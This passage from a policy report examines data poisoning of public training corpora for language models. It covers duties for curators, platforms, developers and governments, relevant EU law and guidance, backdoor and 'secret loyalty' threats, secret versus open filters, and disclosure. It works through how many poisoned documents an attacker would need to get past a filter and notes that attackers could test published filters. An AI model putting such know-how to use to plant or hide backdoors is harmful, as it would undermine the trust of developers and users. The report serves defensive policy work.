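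**Curators.** One improvement by a curator, such as adding hashes, can protect thousands of users. But giving curators the main burden has practical problems. Eighteen people can't read two billion pages, and extra unpaid duties can exhaust the volunteers a project depends on, as happened with xz. If curators were liable for every poisoned page, many would stop publishing. Large companies would then run more crawls of their own, which outsiders couldn't inspect, and universities would have less data.

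A fair minimum for curators would be measures that take little work, such as publishing hashes, securing accounts, keeping a list of changes and naming a security contact. Companies that use the corpus should pay for anything that needs many hours of human review.

**Hosting platforms.** GitHub, Reddit and Hugging Face can see login records that curators can't, so they are better able to discover that one person runs twenty accounts. They can also act fast, as GitHub did after the June 2026 attack on Microsoft. But a platform that removed text because it might mislead a model would delete jokes, fiction and unpopular opinions that people have a right to post. It makes more sense for platforms to focus on fake accounts and malware and leave judgements about training value to whoever builds the corpus.

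**Developers.** A developer chooses the final mix of data, trains the model and decides whether the model may run commands or spend money. It can therefore reduce the damage even from poisoned data that nobody has found. It also earns the revenue from the model. The main objection is that security duties would be hardest on small developers, who rely most on public data and have the fewest security staff. Rules could scale the duties to how many people use a model and what it can do, so that a university's research model faces lighter duties than a coding agent with millions of users.

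**Governments.** Only governments can make free riders pay, and intelligence agencies may know about hostile campaigns that companies can't see. Some of the most useful steps need no new law, such as paying for review in small languages or for an independent team to rebuild a widely used corpus and compare the results. Governments shouldn't decide which claims belong in a corpus, because a state that could label text as poison could use that power against its critics, and some governments run influence campaigns themselves.

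### What the law requires

The binding rules that come closest to this problem are European, and they apply mostly to companies that sell AI systems or software.

| Text | Binding? | Who has duties | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 (data poisoning) | Yes | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 (training-data summary) | Yes | Providers of general-purpose models | In force; older models have until August 2027 |
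| General-purpose AI code of practice | No | Companies that sign it | In use since 2025 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Yes | Software makers; lighter duties for open-source stewards | Mostly applies from December 2027 |
| NIST's taxonomy of attacks (2025) | No | Nobody | Published reference |
| *AI Data Security* (May 2025) | No | Nobody | Published advice |

Article 15 of the AI Act mentions data poisoning by name. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, must, where appropriate, take measures to prevent, detect, respond to and control attacks that manipulate training data. The same provision covers tampering with pretrained components, so buying a model from someone else doesn't exempt a company from addressing poisoning in it.

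These duties were due to begin in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the act, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI built into regulated products, they begin on 2 August 2028, according to ComplexDiscovery, a legal technology news site. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* reports that the Commission's original proposal changed when Articles 9 to 15 would apply but not what they require.

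Even after those dates, Article 15 will have a gap. A bank that builds a credit-scoring system on a general-purpose model will have to address poisoning without having seen the web pages the model learned from. The model's developer must give the bank documentation of the training data's type and origin and how the developer curated it. This may show that the developer used Common Crawl, but it won't reveal a few hundred bad pages. The most capable general-purpose models, which the EU classes as posing systemic risk, must also have adequate cybersecurity, though the article that requires this doesn't mention poisoning.

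Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, even if the model is open source. Under the Commission's template, they name the large public datasets they used and list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content. The postponement did not affect this duty, and the AI Office, which supervises these models for the EU, was still due to get its full enforcement role on 2 August 2026.

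The summaries are mainly meant to help copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest, but they could also help with a recall. If a curator withdrew a well-known dataset, users could see which models had trained on it. The summaries would be much less useful for a backdoor planted on a small website, which would probably fall outside the top 10% of domains.

The code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the act. Its security chapter applies only to the systemic-risk models and deals mostly with theft of a model's parameters. It also includes checking training data for signs of tampering, as a safeguard against insiders. A developer that doesn't sign must still obey the act but can show compliance in other ways.

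The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for products that contain software. It places lighter duties on open-source stewards, organisations that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use. Stewards must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities and report certain exploited vulnerabilities, but regulators can't fine them for breaking these rules. This is a sensible model for dataset curators because it requires basic competence without exposing volunteers to fines. The act doesn't seem to cover curators now, though, because it defines software as computer code. It could apply to a program that downloads images but probably not to the list of images.

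### What official guidance advises

NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, gives researchers and companies a shared vocabulary for attacks and describes known defences. For web-scale data, it suggests that publishers provide hashes and downloaders check them, but the guidance is voluntary.

The guidance that the NSA and its partner agencies issued in May 2025 is more specific about who should do what. Besides the advice on hashes and signatures described earlier, it encourages organisations to ask suppliers of datasets and models to certify formally that they know of no compromised data. This may work between companies with a contract, but a volunteer project has no reason to sign such a certificate and nobody to take responsibility for it. The wording also gives suppliers little incentive to look for poison, since one that never looks can honestly certify that it knows of none. Buyers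 would learn more by asking what the supplier checked and what it found.

### The AI Integrity proposals

Banerjee and Aarne argue in *AI Integrity*, a June 2026 policy paper, that companies won't solve this problem without the US government's help. They focus on the most advanced models and on attackers such as foreign states and company insiders. They distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Subversion ranges from political bias through backdoors to "secret loyalties", where a model would pursue an attacker's interests without a trigger. They say current models aren't capable enough to have secret loyalties.

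For training data, they recommend that developers:

- store datasets where nobody can overwrite them, and require several people to approve any change
- log every filter and transformation
- record the address and collection time of each web document, and the model that wrote each synthetic one
- regularly test filters on samples they know to be bad, to make sure nobody has weakened the filters

Banerjee and Aarne admit that many of these security measures would slow developers down, and that this discourages companies from adopting them. They also call for research into finding the training examples behind a known bad behaviour, which should be easier than searching for every possible kind of poison.

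They want the government to take four steps. NIST would write voluntary standards with three levels of protection. The lowest would defend against about ten professionals with $1 million, and the highest against a state that can assign 1,000 people and nearly $1 billion. Government-led teams would attack volunteer companies' systems in controlled tests, which could become compulsory in the third year for companies with large federal contracts. Research agencies would fund better detectors. Developers and security agencies would exchange warnings through a new information-sharing centre.

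The centre is the most relevant proposal for public data. Banerjee and Aarne note that existing antitrust protections for sharing security information may not cover data poisoning. If one company finds planted pages in a crawl, its lawyers might hesitate to let it warn competitors. An explicit legal safe harbour would remove that worry.

But the proposed members are AI developers, cloud companies and national security agencies. Wikimedia, Common Crawl and the other bodies that could correct the data for everyone aren't on the list. Five large companies could learn about a poisoned source and quietly remove it from their own copies, leaving it in place for everyone else. Adding curators, at least for reports about their own corpora, would fix this at little cost, though small non-profits would probably need funding to take part.

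Some of the paper's evidence is weaker than it sounds. The paper states as fact that a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored DeepSeek R1 by placing text in public GitHub repositories. But Pliny co-wrote the article it cites, and DeepSeek hasn't published R1's training data, so outsiders can't confirm that the model learned the text in training. Banerjee and Aarne also cite the 250-document study as evidence that larger models are easier to backdoor, but that study found that size made no clear difference.

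Banerjee and Aarne conclude that even extraordinarily accurate filters let too much poison through, but they measure the poison as a share of the corpus, which understates how much a good filter helps. If t poisoned tokens must survive and a filter catches a share s of the poison, an attacker has to plant t/(1 − s) tokens. Banerjee and Aarne assume that 287,000 tokens are enough and that the filter catches 99.9%, so the attacker needs 287 million tokens, or 0.00029% of a 100-trillion-token corpus. At their average of 1,150 tokens per document, the filter raises the number of documents the attacker must plant from about 250 to about 250,000. An organised publisher such as the Pravda network could produce that many, but a lone attacker would find it much harder to do so unnoticed.

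In a footnote, they suggest that governments buy models from several developers, so that one model can check another's work. This would help against an insider at a single company, but less against poisoned public data, because all the models may have been trained on the same poisoned page.

### Open or secret

Publishing a corpus lets outsiders find its faults. They found the illegal images in LAION-5B and the expired domains in image datasets, and DFRLab could count Pravda pages in Common Crawl because anyone can search the archive. When a closed model repeats a scam address, only its developer can search the training data for the source. Publishing a corpus also lets other people repeat the cleaning and detect tampering by an insider.

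Graf and colleagues were able to measure how often planted comments survive cleaning because the Olmo team had published its filters, and an attacker could run the same test. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want developers to keep their filters confidential. They also suggest dividing the work so that no single team knows the whole system, though they acknowledge that this could make the filters worse and concentrate power in the few people who know all of it.

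Keeping a filter secret gives the most protection when an attacker gets no feedback. Someone who plants text for a closed model may wait months for its release and still not know whether the text got past the filter. But nobody outside would notice if a secret filter removed most of the writing in a small language. Secrecy also doesn't stop an insider who knows how the filter works.

Curators and developers can combine the two approaches. Curators can publish the corpus, the ordinary cleaning programs and the records of origin, while each developer adds a private filter before training. Anyone can still inspect the public part, but an attacker who has studied it must also get past a filter they haven't seen. The developer can let an independent auditor test the private filter for false positives in different languages. For projects such as Olmo, which publish everything so that others can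 study it, full openness is probably worth the added risk.

Even an open archive can be hard to inspect. Common Crawl's files can't change after publication, so when a publisher asks it to remove pages, Skrenta says, it leaves them out of later crawls and hides them in its public search tools. The journalist Alex Reisner found more than 1,000 domains for which the search tool wrongly reported no captures. Skrenta replied that the tool was designed for searching, not for confirming removals. The dispute was about copyright, but a defender who relied on the tool could wrongly conclude that a poisoned site had never entered the archive. Common Crawl could prevent this mistake by publishing a list of withdrawn addresses, which developers could also use to clean their old copies.

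### Telling curators about a problem

Software researchers usually report a security hole to the maintainers privately, give them a deadline to fix it (often 90 days), and then publish, a practice called coordinated disclosure. It works reasonably well for weaknesses in how a corpus is made, but it doesn't guarantee a fix. The warnings from Carlini and colleagues led several curators to add hashes, but it is still unclear whether Wikimedia has closed the frontrunning gap.

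Poison that is already in a corpus needs different handling, because correcting the dataset doesn't fix the models trained on it. If the curator announces the trigger, anyone can try it on those models, but if the curator says nothing, developers won't know to test them.

A sensible order would be for the curator to confirm the report, save a copy as evidence, and then share the details confidentially with developers who may have used the data. After a short, fixed period, the curator would publish the list of removed items, but could keep the trigger private for longer if important models were still vulnerable. The delay has to be short because the attacker already knows the trigger, and users can't protect themselves from an attack they don't know about.

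Deciding who gets the early warning is harder. The largest companies are easy to reach, but a university or start-up may have trained on the same data. A curator could keep a mailing list for verified maintainers of public models. A long list makes a leak more likely, so the first message might name only the affected files and offer the full details to developers who confirm that they used those files.

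Researchers also need clear rules. In a disclosure policy, a curator can promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith, and require them to work on their own copies, as Graf and colleagues did, and never plant test poison in the live corpus. That promise doesn't protect researchers from prosecutors or other companies. Neither would the safe harbour in *AI Integrity*, which is meant for developers sharing information with one another.

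Developers are likely to find much of the poison, because they have the largest filtering systems and can see how their models behave. Under the AI Act, those with systemic-risk models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, but they have no general duty to tell a public dataset's curator about poison they find in it. A company that keeps quiet even gains a small advantage over competitors that train on the same pages. Requiring developers to report confirmed poison to the curator would cost them little, and everyone else would benefit from checks that a small non-profit could never afford.
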